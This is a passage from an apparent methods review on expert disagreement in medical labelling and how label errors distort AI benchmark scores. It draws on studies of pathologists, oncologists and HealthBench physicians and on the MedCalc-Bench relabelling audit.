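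These figures are high, but the team didn't publish the starting kappa, so the size of the improvement is unknown. The physicians also gained practice while the guideline changed, and they may have learned each other's habits. Giving the finished guideline to a third physician who took no part in the earlier rounds would show how much of the agreement came from the written rules.

In *Labeling instructions matter in biomedical image analysis*, Rädsch, Reinke and colleagues (2022) compared three kinds of instruction by having 864 annotators outline instruments in 14,040 surgical images. Annotators received a short text, a longer text with counterexamples and unusual cases, or the longer text with example pictures. The longer text alone brought no improvement. With pictures, the odds of a severe error, meaning an outline that missed the instrument completely, were 0.37 times the odds with the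 short text. Most of the improvement was on difficult images.

A similar approach might work for contexts, although these annotators were crowdworkers and employees of labelling companies, not doctors, and a picture is an obvious aid for a visual task. A project could attach two reports to the entry on kidney cysts, one that the entry fits and one that it narrowly doesn't, instead of adding more text.

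### Following a suggestion

People who see a suggested answer tend to stay close to it, an effect known as anchoring. An existing tag can act as such a suggestion. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) found anchoring among crowdworkers who saw labels from a language model, but did not establish whether specialists would resist it better.

In *Intricacies of human–AI interaction in dynamic decision-making for precision oncology* (Niraula, Cuneo and colleagues, 2025), nine physicians who treat cancer with radiation chose a dose for the rest of treatment for each of eight lung cancer patients. Eight physicians did the same for nine liver cancer patients. After seeing the dose an AI system recommended, they changed 57% of the lung decisions and 47% of the liver decisions, mostly towards the recommendation.

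Agreement between the physicians rose, as measured by the intraclass correlation:

| Patients | Before the AI advice (95% interval) | After the AI advice (95% interval) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Lung cancer | 0.10 (0.00 to 0.43) | 0.20 (0.04 to 0.58) |
| Liver cancer | 0.12 (0.00 to 0.43) | 0.20 (0.05 to 0.54) |

The intervals overlap so much that the true increase could be very small. Some of it may also have come from thinking about each patient a second time, since the AI advice always came after the first decision. More importantly, nobody knew the correct dose, so the physicians may have come to agree on better or worse doses. Two physicians changed none of their lung decisions after seeing the advice, and one of them explained that earlier clinical trials had found no benefit from higher doses.

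A much larger project suggests that specialists do reject many suggested labels. *RSNA Large Language Model Benchmark Dataset for Chest Radiographs of Cardiothoracic Disease* (Wei, Flanders and colleagues, 2026) describes REVEAL-CXR, a benchmark of chest X-rays. Language models generated suggested labels from the original reports of 1,000 X-ray studies. Three of the 17 participating chest radiologists then looked at each study's images without the report and chose "agree all", "agree mostly" or "disagree" for the labels.

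The radiologists clearly didn't approve every suggestion. In 61.9% of the studies, at least two of the three did not fully accept it. This figure overstates how often they thought the suggestion was wrong, because the team counted "agree mostly" as disagreement after finding that the radiologists hadn't used the two options consistently.

The benchmark itself is less reassuring, because its 200 studies all come from the 381 in which at least two radiologists accepted every suggested label. This excluded the studies in which most of the radiologists rejected at least one suggestion, leaving only those in which anchoring could have gone unnoticed. Three radiologists verified each study, which Wei and colleagues argue should keep the suggestions from reducing accuracy, but all three saw the same suggestions and so weren't fully independent. Since no group labelled the images from scratch, it's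 impossible to tell how many of the accepted labels the radiologists would have chosen themselves.

The agreement figure is also weaker than it looks. Kappa was 0.622, but this compares each radiologist with a majority that includes their own vote. Three people answering at random would score about 0.5 on this measure. When one of three radiologists dissents, one in three differs from the majority, but two of the three possible pairs disagree. The disagreement between pairs is therefore twice as large, which gives a kappa of roughly

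1 − 2 × (1 − 0.622) = 0.24

This is agreement on whether to accept a whole set of labels, which is a strict test. For most individual findings, kappa against the majority was above 0.7, but it was 0.484 for airspace opacity (cloudy areas in the lung).

A simple precaution is to ask annotators for their own answer first. In *WhoSaidIt* (2026), a text-labelling project, annotators saw the AI model's answer only after recording their own. Urologists could write down the diagnosis and advice before opening the context database, then choose their tags. Keeping their answers from before and after they open the database would make it possible to count how often it changed a urologist's mind and have a colleague check those cases.

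### An experiment to test the claim

None of these studies isolates the effect of a shared context database on specialists reading reports. A direct test would have the same urologists label similar reports with and without one. They can't simply do one half of the work after the other, because they would remember the thresholds they had read. It is better to divide the database by disease:

1. Choose 100 contexts and find four reports to which each applies, making 400 reports.
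2. Put eight urologists into two groups. One group can use the first 50 contexts but not the other 50, and the other group gets the reverse.
3. Have two urologists from each group label every report independently. Each report then has two labels made with the database and two made without it.
4. Ask three urologists from another hospital to agree on the correct answer to each question. They see the reports and the official guideline, but not the database or anyone's labels.
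5. Compare the two conditions on agreement, accuracy and time.

All annotators should choose from the same list of diagnoses and treatments, whether or not they use the database. Otherwise, the database would make labels more consistent only by standardizing their wording, and a plain list would be a simpler way to get the same benefit. The list should also have separate entries for treatments that a broad tag combines, such as needle drainage and surgery.

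If the sample contained only easy reports, a database could do little to improve agreement. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026), experts agreed with one another 93% of the time on texts that AI models labelled alike, but only 60% of the time on texts where the models differed. Running several AI models on the candidate reports first would be an inexpensive way to find enough difficult ones.

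If errors were independent, 400 reports would be roughly enough to detect a fall in wrong labels from 10% to 5%. But one bad context can cause wrong labels in all four of its reports, so the precision would be lower. This is why 100 contexts with four reports each are better than 20 contexts with 20 reports each.

The experiment could measure shared errors directly by adding ten contexts with a deliberate mistake, such as a shifted threshold. Four reports per context, with two urologists using the database for each report, would give 80 chances to notice a mistake. The team would analyse these reports separately, tell the urologists about the mistakes afterwards and keep the labels out of any benchmark.

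If agreement and accuracy both rose, the claim would be right in the most important sense, because the labels would be more trustworthy. If only agreement rose, the database would make scoring easier without making the labels more trustworthy. If agreement rose but accuracy fell, the database would have introduced more shared errors than the careless errors it prevented.

The whole experiment needs 1,600 readings, or about 130 hours of urologists' time at a guess of five minutes each, plus the ten faulty contexts and the panel's work. Jin and colleagues could learn something from a much smaller test, in which two of their urologists independently relabel 50 random reports using the database and a urologist from another hospital labels the same 50 without it. This would roughly measure agreement within the team, and the outside urologist's disagreements would show which contexts to check first.

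## Why specialists disagree even with the same rules

Urologists who share a context database and a labelling manual sometimes still record different answers. The remedy depends on the cause, and only some causes are faults in the rules. The table shows six causes of disagreement for the man with the 5.2 cm kidney cyst.

| Cause | Example | Would a better rule help? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Slip | One urologist reads 5.2 cm as 2.5 cm | Hardly. A second reader would |
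| Missing information | The report doesn't mention pain, so each urologist assumes something different | Only by telling both to abstain |
| Vague question | "What treatment is advisable?" could mean now or if the cyst grows | Yes |
| Different thresholds for action | Both notice 0.8 cm of growth, but only one thinks it justifies a needle | Partly. The rule can set a threshold, but someone has to choose it |
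| Different training | One learned to avoid drainage because cysts often refill | Partly, with joint training |
| More than one defensible answer | The man has no pain, and both monitoring and drainage are reasonable | No. A rule could only pick one |

In *The impact of inconsistent human annotations on AI driven clinical decision making*, Sylolypavan, Sleeman and colleagues (2023) give a shorter list of causes: too little information, too little expertise, human error and subjective judgement. Researchers can't tell from two differing labels alone which cause is responsible, but they can separate some of the causes by keeping the reader, the patient or the information the same.

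### Breast biopsies and the inconsistent reader

*Diagnostic Concordance Among Pathologists Interpreting Breast Biopsy Specimens* (Elmore, Longton et al., 2015) compared the diagnoses of 115 American pathologists with those of a panel of three leading breast pathologists. The panel members first diagnosed 240 biopsies independently, then settled their differences in discussion. Each of the 115 pathologists diagnosed 60 of these biopsies, using one slide per biopsy. Overall, their diagnoses matched the panel's 75.3% of the time.

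*Photon Absorption Remote Sensing Imaging of Breast Needle Core Biopsies* cites a study in which pathologists reread biopsies they had diagnosed themselves about six months earlier. The table compares the two sets of results.

| Diagnosis | Agreement with the panel | Agreement with own earlier reading |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Invasive cancer | 96% | 92% |
| Ductal carcinoma in situ (cancer cells confined to the milk ducts) | 84% | 84% |
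| Atypia (abnormal cells that are not cancer but raise the risk of it) | 48% | 53% |

The columns come from different studies, so small differences between them mean little. But on atypia, pathologists agreed with their own earlier diagnoses hardly more often than with the panel's, so differences in training can't be the main cause of disagreement. Breast tissue changes gradually from normal to cancerous, and a pathologist may classify the same biopsy differently on different days if it is near the boundary between two categories.

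Better rules might still have helped, because Elmore and colleagues gave the participants no standard definitions. Pathologists who saw fewer breast cases each week disagreed with the panel more often, but even the three experts unanimously agreed on only 75% of the biopsies before their discussion. The overall agreement rate of 75.3% also depends on the mix of cases. Elmore and colleagues deliberately made atypia 30% of the set, so agreement in everyday practice is probably higher.

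### Missing facts and thresholds for action

Giving specialists a missing fact can greatly reduce their disagreement. In *Oncotype DX results increase concordance in adjuvant chemotherapy recommendations*, American and Italian oncologists decided whether patients with early breast cancer needed chemotherapy, before and after seeing the result of a genomic test that estimates the risk of recurrence. Seeing the result raised average agreement between oncologists (kappa) from 0.47 to 0.85 and cut conflicting recommendations from 27% to 7%.

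Agreement (kappa) rose from 0.39 to 0.90 among junior oncologists, but only from 0.54 to 0.76 among senior ones. The juniors may have followed the score more closely. The test result probably helped partly by giving the oncologists information they had lacked and partly by serving as a rule. The rise in agreement doesn't show that their decisions improved.

Specialists with the same facts can still differ on how much evidence they need before acting. *Timing of Initiation of Palliative Chemotherapy in Asymptomatic Patients* gave oncologists nine written cases of metastatic pancreatic cancer. Agreement on when to start treatment was only slight in four cases and perfect in two, where the disease had progressed during a six-week delay. In another two cases, most European oncologists preferred to wait, while those in the United States and the Asia-Pacific region preferred to start at once. A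 labelling manual could make everyone record the same answer, but only by adopting one region's preference.

Specialists can also apply the same precise rule correctly and reach different answers when the rule depends on an imprecise judgement. For example, many cancer treatments are only for patients with a good performance status, a score for how well someone manages daily life. In *How do clinicians rate patient's performance status using the ECOG performance scale*, agreement among clinicians scoring the same written cases never exceeded 60%, although training and experience helped slightly. The clinicians also gave better scores to patients who seemed to have socially desirable qualities.

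### Eleven tumour boards and ten patients

Tumour boards are meetings where surgeons, oncologists, radiologists and other specialists agree on a plan. In *Variation Between Multidisciplinary Tumor Boards in Clinical Staging and Treatment Recommendations*, 11 Dutch boards discussed the same ten lung cancer patients, with identical histories, test results and scans. On average, two boards agreed on the stage 63.5% of the time and on the treatment 57.3% of the time.

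The study used Randolph's kappa, which sets chance agreement at one divided by the number of options. It was 0.54 for stage and 0.43 for treatment. (The abstract gives 0.53 and 0.44, but the published votes reproduce the first pair.) Three of the patients show how loosely the two kinds of agreement are connected:

| Patient | Stage, with number of boards | Treatment, with number of boards |
| --- | --- | --- |
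| 5 | IIIA (7), IIIB (4) | Drugs or radiation before possible surgery (6), surgery (5) |
| 8 | IIIA (11) | Surgery (8), drugs or radiation before possible surgery (2), other (1) |
| 10 | I (4), II (5), IIIA (2) | Surgery (9), other (2) |

All the boards gave patient 8 the same stage, yet they recommended three different treatments. For patient 10, they chose three different stages, but nine of the 11 boards recommended surgery. A project that measures agreement on stage therefore also needs to measure agreement on treatment.

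The Dutch guideline didn't prevent this variation. In 79 of 110 reviews (72%), the boards proposed the next step it called for. Part of the problem was that the guidelines recommended surgical sampling of the lymph nodes when clinical suspicion was high and other tests were negative, which left each board to decide what counted as "high". Clearer wording could fix that, but the boards would still lack good trials comparing the treatments.

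These figures probably overstate disagreement in ordinary cases, because the researchers chose patients who were difficult to stage or treat. Many boards also asked for further tests, so their final plans might have been more alike.

Agreement can be even lower when doctors compare complete treatment plans. In *Vignette-based comparative analysis of ChatGPT and specialist treatment decisions for rheumatic patients*, raters said whether they preferred ChatGPT's plan or a specialist's. Kappa was −0.03 for first-line and 0.24 for second-line treatment. But this disagreement does little harm if both plans are acceptable.

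### Eleven consultants and eleven models

Sylolypavan and colleagues studied how such differences affect an AI system. Eleven intensive care consultants in Glasgow each labelled the same 60 patient records on a scale from A (relatively stable) to E (severely unstable). Each record contained six values, such as heart rate, blood pressure and drug doses. Agreement between the consultants, measured by Fleiss' kappa, was 0.383.

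The team then trained a separate model on each consultant's labels and ran all 11 on 2,600 records from another intensive care database, HiRID. Half came from patients who left intensive care alive within the hour and half from patients who died within the hour. Kappa between pairs of models averaged 0.255 and ranged from −0.01 to 0.48. Fleiss' kappa was 0.174 for the patients who left alive and 0.267 for those who died.

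Two consultants, C2 and C8, had different labelling habits that carried over to the models trained on their labels. C2 put six of the 60 patients in category E and two in the middle category, C, while C8 put one in E and 22 in C. On the outside data, C2's model assigned E to 11.2% of records and C8's to 1.5%. Carelessness is an unlikely explanation for the difference, because both consultants had labelled consistently enough for a model to learn their rules fairly well.

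The figure of 0.255 compares the models, not the consultants themselves. Sixty examples are very few for training, so some models may have differed because they learned their consultant's rules badly.

The team also combined the consultants' labels by majority vote. On the outside data, a model trained on the vote of all 11 consultants had an F1 score of 0.254, while one trained on the vote of only those whose labels were easiest to learn scored 0.438. Sylolypavan and colleagues conclude that a project should check whether a model can learn each expert's labels before combining them.

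That conclusion needs more support. The test favoured models that used the extreme categories, because it counted only A as correct for patients who left alive and only E for those who died. A model could also easily learn from a consultant who applied a simple but wrong rule.

### What drives disagreement in HealthBench

A much larger set of judgments comes from HealthBench, OpenAI's collection of AI answers to health questions, where physicians mark whether an answer meets a given criterion. Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, analysed 60,896 of these judgments, made by 186 physicians on 29,511 answer-criterion pairs. The physicians disagreed on 22.5% of the pairs. Since they marked criteria as met 77% of the time, this corresponds to a kappa of roughly 0.37.

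Borgohain and Mariathas fitted a model that treats each label (1 for met, 0 for not met) as a sum:

label = overall average + physician's strictness + effect of the criterion + remainder

The model estimates how much each part varies between judgments.

| Part | Variance | Share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Physician | 0.0043 | 2.4% |
| Criterion | 0.0286 | 15.8% |
| Remainder | 0.1477 | 81.8% |

The remainder includes differences in answer quality as well as disagreement, because the model has no term for quality. If one answer clearly meets a criterion and another clearly fails it, that difference goes into the remainder even when every physician agrees.

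The disagreement rate can be used to roughly separate the sources of variance. With yes/no labels, the variance within a case is half the rate at which two physicians disagree, or about 0.11. Subtracting the 0.0043 due to differences in physicians' general strictness leaves about 0.106. So nearly 60% of the total variance comes from physicians judging the same answer differently for reasons other than general strictness, and a little over 20% comes from differences between answers that the physicians agree on.

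Differences between physicians explained only a small share of the variation, which means that few physicians were consistently strict or lenient. Borgohain and Mariathas identified seven outlier physicians, but removing those physicians' votes lowered the disagreement rate by only 0.06 percentage points. Differences between criteria explained 15.8% of the variation in labels but only 3.6% to 6.9% of the variation in whether physicians disagreed. Rewriting the worst criteria would therefore probably reduce disagreement only a little, although nobody tested this.

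Missing information mattered more. For 8,526 cases, a separate group of physicians had recorded whether the question lacked context or was ambiguous, or whether medicine had no clear answer.

| Type of uncertainty | Cases | Disagreement | Odds ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 2,730 | 13.2% | 1 |
| Only genuine medical uncertainty | 2,376 | 13.4% | 1.01 |
| Missing context or ambiguous wording | 3,420 | 28.0% | 2.55 |

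The odds of disagreement are about 2.55 times as high for questions with missing context or ambiguous wording (0.280/0.720 = 0.39) as for questions with no uncertainty (0.132/0.868 = 0.15). The odds are the share of cases with disagreement divided by the share without.

This type of uncertainty explains only 3.4% of the variation in disagreement, but if better questions lowered the disagreement rate in those 3,420 cases to 13.2%, about three in ten of all the disagreements in this group would disappear. This estimate assumes that the missing context caused the disagreement. The criteria may also have contributed, since physicians disagreed most often (30.0%) when judging whether an answer included a request for necessary context.

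Surprisingly, genuine medical uncertainty made no difference to disagreement among the physicians, probably because they were grading answers rather than choosing treatments. When the evidence is unclear, they can easily agree that an answer should have said so. Urologists who have to record one treatment for the same patient might still disagree, so this result may not carry over to benchmarks like RJUA-MedDQA.

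In 94.1% of cases only two physicians gave a judgment, so a disagreement could reflect one unusual opinion or a real division in the profession. No physician judged the same case twice, so the remainder mixes firm opinions about particular cases with passing inconsistency. Borgohain and Mariathas suggest that inconsistency could make up 20% to 40% of the remainder, but they base this estimate on the rereading of atypia, a very different task.

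### Agreement depends on what is judged

The same physicians can agree well on one quality of an answer and poorly on another. In *CQA-EVAL*, Bologna, Pan and colleagues (2025) had three physicians judge each of 300 answers to patients' questions, both as a whole and sentence by sentence. The table gives Randolph's kappa, with two ways of scoring the sentences.

| Quality | Whole answer | Sentence by sentence |
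| --- | --- | --- |
| Correctness | 0.74 | 0.90 or 0.88 |
| Relevance | 0.71 | 0.32 or 0.29 |
| Disclosure of risks | 0.24 | 0.43 or 0.27 |

A physician can judge whether a sentence is correct without reading the rest of the answer, but not whether it is relevant. Risks are hardest to judge because the physician has to think of what the answer should have said. Bologna and colleagues suggest a checklist of risks, which would let physicians answer a series of yes/no questions instead of searching for omissions. A similar checklist could help urologists label treatment advice.

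The high agreement figures for correctness warrant some caution because nearly all the sentences were correct. With such lopsided labels, Randolph's kappa, like AC1, can reach 0.90 even if physicians never agree on which sentences are wrong.

MedQADE, the German benchmark described in *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions*, shows a similar contrast. Ten physicians judged the same answers to 200 questions without discussing them. They agreed on correctness 84.1% of the time, with an average kappa of 0.612. Krippendorff's alpha was only 0.208 for their ratings of whether a question was easy, medium or hard. They had a reference answer to help them judge correctness, but nothing comparable for difficulty. A benchmark that reports scores for "hard" questions should therefore use several physicians' ratings to decide which questions are hard.

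The physicians also abstained more on harder questions, with the median rate rising from 2.7% in the easiest group to 13.7% in the hardest.

Detailed criteria don't guarantee agreement either. *ClinConsensus* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026) has 30 yes/no criteria for each of 2,500 Chinese medical cases. Two groups of physicians independently judged whether answers from 11 AI models met the criteria, with each group making 82,500 decisions. Agreement, measured as the average of the F1 scores for "met" and "not met", ranged from 0.706 for Kimi K2.5's answers to 0.837 for DeepSeek V3.2's.

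The physicians often disagreed about answers that were broadly sensible but only implied an important detail, such as when to seek emergency care or what limits apply to a drug. A rule about whether implied information counts could settle many of these cases. Some of the variation between models may come from the physicians, because different numbers of them judged each model, and one group was mostly residents while the other was mostly senior doctors.

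Physicians sometimes disagree more about diagnosis than about treatment. In *Scaling Clinical Judgment to Evaluate Medical AI* (2026), physicians scoring AI answers against written criteria agreed 95% of the time on one set of treatment cases but 67% on one set of diagnostic cases. The Dutch tumour boards had to choose a treatment plan themselves, which is harder than checking someone else's plan against written criteria.

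### One right answer or a spread of opinion

Most benchmarks settle disagreements and keep one label. Some researchers would rather keep every expert's answer and score AI systems against the whole spread. A study of expert breast pathologists in Britain and Ireland gives both sides evidence. In *Diagnostic interobserver variability of atypia assessment in columnar cell lesions*, 13 of them judged whether ten difficult biopsies showed atypia. Kappa was 0.22. They then discussed the cases at two meetings, after which 11 or nine of them gave an opinion on each. These are four of the ten results:

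| Biopsy | Before discussion (atypia – no atypia) | After discussion (atypia – no atypia) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 9–4 | 11–0 |
| 7 | 10–3 | 3–6 |
| 9 | 11–2 | 11–0 |
| 10 | 7–6 | 5–4 |

The best argument for a single, adjudicated answer is that some of the initial answers are mistakes. On biopsy 7, three pathologists rejected atypia at first and six did afterwards, so at least three changed their minds. A benchmark that kept the first vote would have given most of the credit to a diagnosis the group later rejected. A pooled answer is also steadier than an individual one. In MedQADE, physicians agreed more with their colleagues' majority answer (kappa 0.709) than with each other's individual answers (0.612).

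The best argument for keeping all the specialists' labels is that some disagreements remain after careful discussion. The pathologists were still divided on six of the ten biopsies after their meetings. A single label for biopsy 10 would hide a 5–4 vote that one person could have reversed. In the American study, the panel's final diagnosis differed from the participants' most common one on 17 biopsies where the panel's own members had disagreed at first. Borgohain and Mariathas argue that keeping all the labels would show whether an AI system was wrong or had merely agreed with a minority of physicians.

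In *How to Evaluate Medical AI* (2025), experts often differed more from one another than the AI systems did from the experts' consensus, so the paper proposes measures that compare an AI system with the range of expert opinion. *AI Consilium* (Bokov, Panin and colleagues, 2026) notes that in some settings, second opinions change the treatment more often than the diagnosis, and that researchers can't always tell which opinion was better.

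### A three-to-two split

Suppose five urologists read the report on the 5.2 cm kidney cyst, and three advise needle drainage while two advise monitoring. An AI system's score depends on how the benchmark handles this disagreement.

| System's answer | Majority label only | Share of urologists who agree | Any urologist's answer accepted |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Drainage | 1 | 0.6 | 1 |
| Monitoring | 0 | 0.4 | 1 |
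| Surgery | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Scoring against the majority label marks monitoring as wrong, just like surgery, even though two of the five urologists chose monitoring and none chose surgery. Scoring each answer by the share of urologists who chose it separates the two, but a system that gives a single answer can then score at most 0.6. It helps to compare that score with how often the urologists agree with each other. Four of the ten possible pairs agree, so a urologist agrees with a colleague 40% of the time on average. A system that answers "monitoring" also agrees with 40% of the urologists, and one that answers "drainage" agrees with 60%. Accepting any urologist's answer is more lenient, but it would also reward a system that repeated one urologist's mistake.

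A different panel could have reached a different majority. If 60% of all urologists would choose drainage, another panel of five would favour monitoring 32% of the time. With only five votes, the true share of urologists who would choose drainage could plausibly be anywhere from 23% to 88%.

Before choosing a scoring method, the team should ask the five urologists for their reasons:

- If one of the two who advised monitoring had read 5.2 cm as 2.5 cm, that urologist should correct the answer, and the split might become 4–1.
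- If three assumed that the man was in pain and two assumed that he wasn't, the report lacks a necessary fact. The team should add it to the question or change the label to "cannot be determined".
- If the question was supposed to mean "What does the supplied passage recommend?", the label is "consider needle drainage", and the team should reword the question.
- If all five understood the question, knew that he had no pain and still disagreed, both answers are defensible. The team should keep the 3–2 vote and accept either answer in the main score.

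Five readings per question are expensive, so a project could start with two. It could add three more only when the first two disagree and an adjudicator finds no slip, missing fact or unclear wording that explains why. In the Munich myeloma study, most disagreements were differences in wording or minor mistakes, so few questions would need the extra readings.

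## How label errors distort scores, and how to find and correct them

Even careful annotation can leave some labels wrong. In the Munich myeloma study, a review of the cases where the AI system's answers differed from the annotators' found 11 annotation errors and 39 cases in which both answers were defensible. Wrong labels lower the scores of accurate systems and can raise the scores of inaccurate ones.

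### The effect on a score

Suppose a system answers correctly with probability a, and a share e of the labels is wrong. The system earns a point if its answer and the label are both right, which has probability a(1 − e). It also earns a point if both are wrong in the same way. If m is the probability that a wrong answer matches a wrong label, this adds (1 − a)em:

expected score = a(1 − e) + (1 − a)em

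With a = 0.95, e = 0.10 and m = 0, the score is 0.95 × 0.90 = 0.855. The value of m depends partly on the answer format. It can be close to 0 for written advice. It is 1/3 if a system picks at random among the three wrong options of a multiple-choice question, and 1 for a yes/no question, which has only one wrong answer. The table shows expected scores when 10% of the labels are wrong.

| True accuracy | m = 0 | m = 1/3 | m = 1 |
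| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.00 | 0.900 | 0.900 | 0.900 |
| 0.95 | 0.855 | 0.857 | 0.860 |
| 0.90 | 0.810 | 0.813 | 0.820 |
| 0.70 | 0.630 | 0.640 | 0.660 |

Even a perfect system can't score above 0.90. Strong systems lose the most points because more of their correct answers are marked wrong. When m is 0, the perfect system loses 10 points and the weakest system in the table loses 7.

Label errors multiply the gap between two systems by 1 − e − em, so when e is 0.1, a true gap of 5 points becomes 4.5 points if m is 0 and 4 points if m is 1. This has little effect on the ranking if both systems answer the same questions. When m is 0, neither system scores on the mislabelled questions, so the comparison is about as precise as one on a benchmark with a tenth fewer questions. *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021) estimated that at least 3.3% of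 labels were wrong on average across ten widely used test sets, yet correcting them left the models' rankings unchanged. Label errors affect absolute scores more. With e still at 0.1, a hospital that required a score of 90% would reject a system that is right 95% of the time.

### When errors fall on the same questions

The formula assumes that a system is no more likely to be wrong on mislabelled questions than on others. But a blurred photograph or an ambiguous question can mislead both the annotators and the system, so their errors tend to fall on the same questions.

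Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for how often two models are wrong about the same claim. It works equally well for a set of labels and a system:

overlap = pq + ρ√(p(1 − p)q(1 − q))

Here p is the share of wrong labels, q is the share of wrong answers, and ρ is the correlation between the two kinds of error. The next table applies the formula to yes/no questions with 10% wrong labels and a system whose true accuracy is 95%.

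| Correlation | Questions on which both are wrong | Score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| −0.08 (lowest possible) | 0% | 0.85 |
| 0 (independent) | 0.5% | 0.86 |
| 0.25 | 2.1% | 0.89 |
| 0.69 (highest possible) | 5% | 0.95 |

The same system can therefore score from 0.85 to 0.95. Gorbett and colleagues report a correlation of 0.25 between the text answers of pairs of models. The correlation between specialists and a model could be lower, since people and models learn differently.

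Clustering can also reverse a ranking. In this example, two systems answer 1,000 questions, of which 100 have wrong labels.

| | System A | System B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Right answers on the 900 correctly labelled questions | 855 | 855 |
| Right answers on the 100 mislabelled questions | 95 | 0 |
| Answers that match a wrong label | 0 | 100 |
| True accuracy | 95.0% | 85.5% |
| Score | 85.5% | 95.5% |

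System B is an extreme case, but a system could come close to it if it was trained on the same hospital's labels, or if the benchmark's inputs included the faulty context that misled the annotators.

The risk is greater when a language model makes the labels. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random. The researchers then used one model's answers as the reference labels. Models less accurate than the labeling model scored too high, especially those from the same company, and more accurate models scored too low.

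### The MedCalc-Bench audit

MedCalc-Bench tests whether a system can calculate medical scores, such as the Glasgow Coma Scale for consciousness, from a written case. Its 11,100 items cover 55 calculations. GPT-4, a language model, did much of the labelling that specialists do in other benchmarks. GPT-3.5 matched the cases with suitable calculations, GPT-4 extracted the necessary facts, and the creators' programs calculated the answers. The creators also reviewed the 1,047 test items by hand. Its share of wrong labels therefore can't be used to estimate the share in a benchmark labelled by specialists, but the benchmark does show how wrong labels affect scores.

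Ye, Tawfik and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight*, checked the test items in three phases:

1. **Automated audit.** Gemini 2.5 Pro, a language model with access to web search, examined each label together with the facts and formula behind it. It did this five times per item, and an item counted as a likely error if at least four runs objected. This flagged 279 items (26.6%). A physician looked at seven of them and agreed with the objection each time.
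2. **Blind recomputation.** Five new runs of the same model saw only the case and the question, and calculated the answer with web search and a programming tool. They could also answer that the case didn't contain enough information. If at least four runs agreed, or three agreed and another came close, their answer became the new label. This produced labels for 887 items. Of these, 220 differed from the original by more than 5%, and another 66 said that the score was impossible to calculate. Together they make up 27.3% of the test set.
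3. **Physician review.** Three physicians recalculated 50 of the most contested items, with one physician per item. They saw neither label. The new labels matched their answers on 37 items (74%) and the original labels on 10 (20%).

The errors came from every stage of the labelling. GPT-4 mistook a haemoglobin of 17.1 g/dL for an albumin result, although an albumin level that high is physiologically impossible. One program counted part of the Glasgow Coma Scale twice. Another item asked for a sodium value corrected for high blood sugar, but the patient's blood sugar was dangerously low, so the correct response is that the calculation doesn't apply.

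Ye and colleagues call their 27% error estimate a minimum because they counted the 160 items without a new label as correct, and those are probably the hardest. But they also counted every flagged label as wrong, although the physicians agreed with a fifth of the original labels they checked. If a fifth of all 286 flagged labels were correct, about 229 would be wrong, or 22% of the test set. The true share could be higher or lower, since the physicians saw only contested items. An earlier clinician review by another team recommended removing 10.3% of the test items. The close match between the first two phases is weak confirmation, because both used the same model.

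### What the wrong labels did to scores and training

In February 2026, Ye and colleagues tested four leading models on the 887 relabelled items. The models scored between 62.5% and 69.4% with the original labels, and 16 to 23 percentage points higher with the corrected ones.

The formula explains why the original scores were so similar. Since 286 of the 887 labels had changed, a system that gave every corrected answer would have scored only about 68% against the original labels. All four models scored close to that, so their scores reflected errors in the labels more than the models' ability.

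The corrected scores may be slightly too high. Most of the new labels came from Gemini 2.5 Pro, so a model that makes the same mistakes gets credit for them. Up to 7 points of the increase come from the 66 unanswerable items. The original labels always gave a number or a date, so a model that correctly declined to answer was marked wrong.

Wrong labels can also harm models trained on them. Ye and colleagues trained two copies of a small model, Qwen3-8B, on the same 4,593 items, one with the original labels and the other with recomputed labels. They rewarded each copy when its answer matched the label.

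| Test | Original labels | Recomputed labels | Difference (points) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50 items with physicians' answers | 38.4% | 51.9% | 13.5 |
| 887 items with recomputed answers | 62.6% | 71.4% | 8.7 |
| Three other medical test sets | | | About 1 |

Before training, the model had scored 28% on the physicians' 50 items, so training improved its score even with the flawed labels. The difference of 13.5 points is probably larger than a typical benefit, because the team had chosen those items for their conflicting labels. The published interval of 10.6 to 16.6 points is very narrow for a test of 50 questions, so it probably reflects variation between stages of training and not the choice of questions.

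The audit has two main limits. Only one physician answered each contested item, so nobody knows how often a second would have agreed, and some of the 13 mismatches with the new labels may be the physician's error. The five model runs also weren't independent, because they used the same model and instructions. If Gemini misunderstood a scoring rule, all five runs could repeat the mistake, and it would pass the vote.

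### A correction procedure for expert labels

The audit's basic approach, using models to choose what specialists recheck, also suits benchmarks that specialists labelled in the first place. For a benchmark like RJUA-MedDQA, the steps would be:

1. Run several strong systems on all the questions, without giving them the benchmark's contexts.
2. List the questions on which the systems agree with one another but not with the label.
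3. Add a random sample of the remaining questions and mix the two groups.
4. Have specialists who didn't write the labels answer these questions without seeing the labels or the systems' answers.
5. Where their answers differ from the labels, have an adjudicator decide which is right and identify the cause.
6. Trace each error to its context, and correct every report with the same fault.
7. Publish the corrected labels under a new version number.

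In *Are LLMs Better than Reported?*, Nahum, Calderon and colleagues (2024) tested a similar method on four non-medical datasets whose labels indicate whether one text is consistent with another. Four language models, each given four differently worded instructions, relabelled a sample from each dataset. Two of the researchers then judged every item on which the models' combined answer differed from the original label, without seeing the answer or the label. They found errors in 6% to 21% of the labels, and the models' scores rose by up to 15% after correction.

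In that study, only 28% to 62% of the disagreements turned out to be label errors, depending on the dataset. The share rose to over two-thirds when the models were more than 95% confident. Models are therefore useful for choosing which labels to review, but they shouldn't overwrite labels automatically.

Adding more models doesn't remove this problem. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. Gorbett and colleagues found that choosing models from different companies lowered the correlation between errors but made no consistent difference to how often two models accepted the same false claim.

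### Why the review needs a random sample

Checking only the questions on which systems disagree with the label would make the benchmark look better than it is. Corrections would only add points for the systems that disagreed, and labels would stay wrong where the systems and the annotators made the same mistake.

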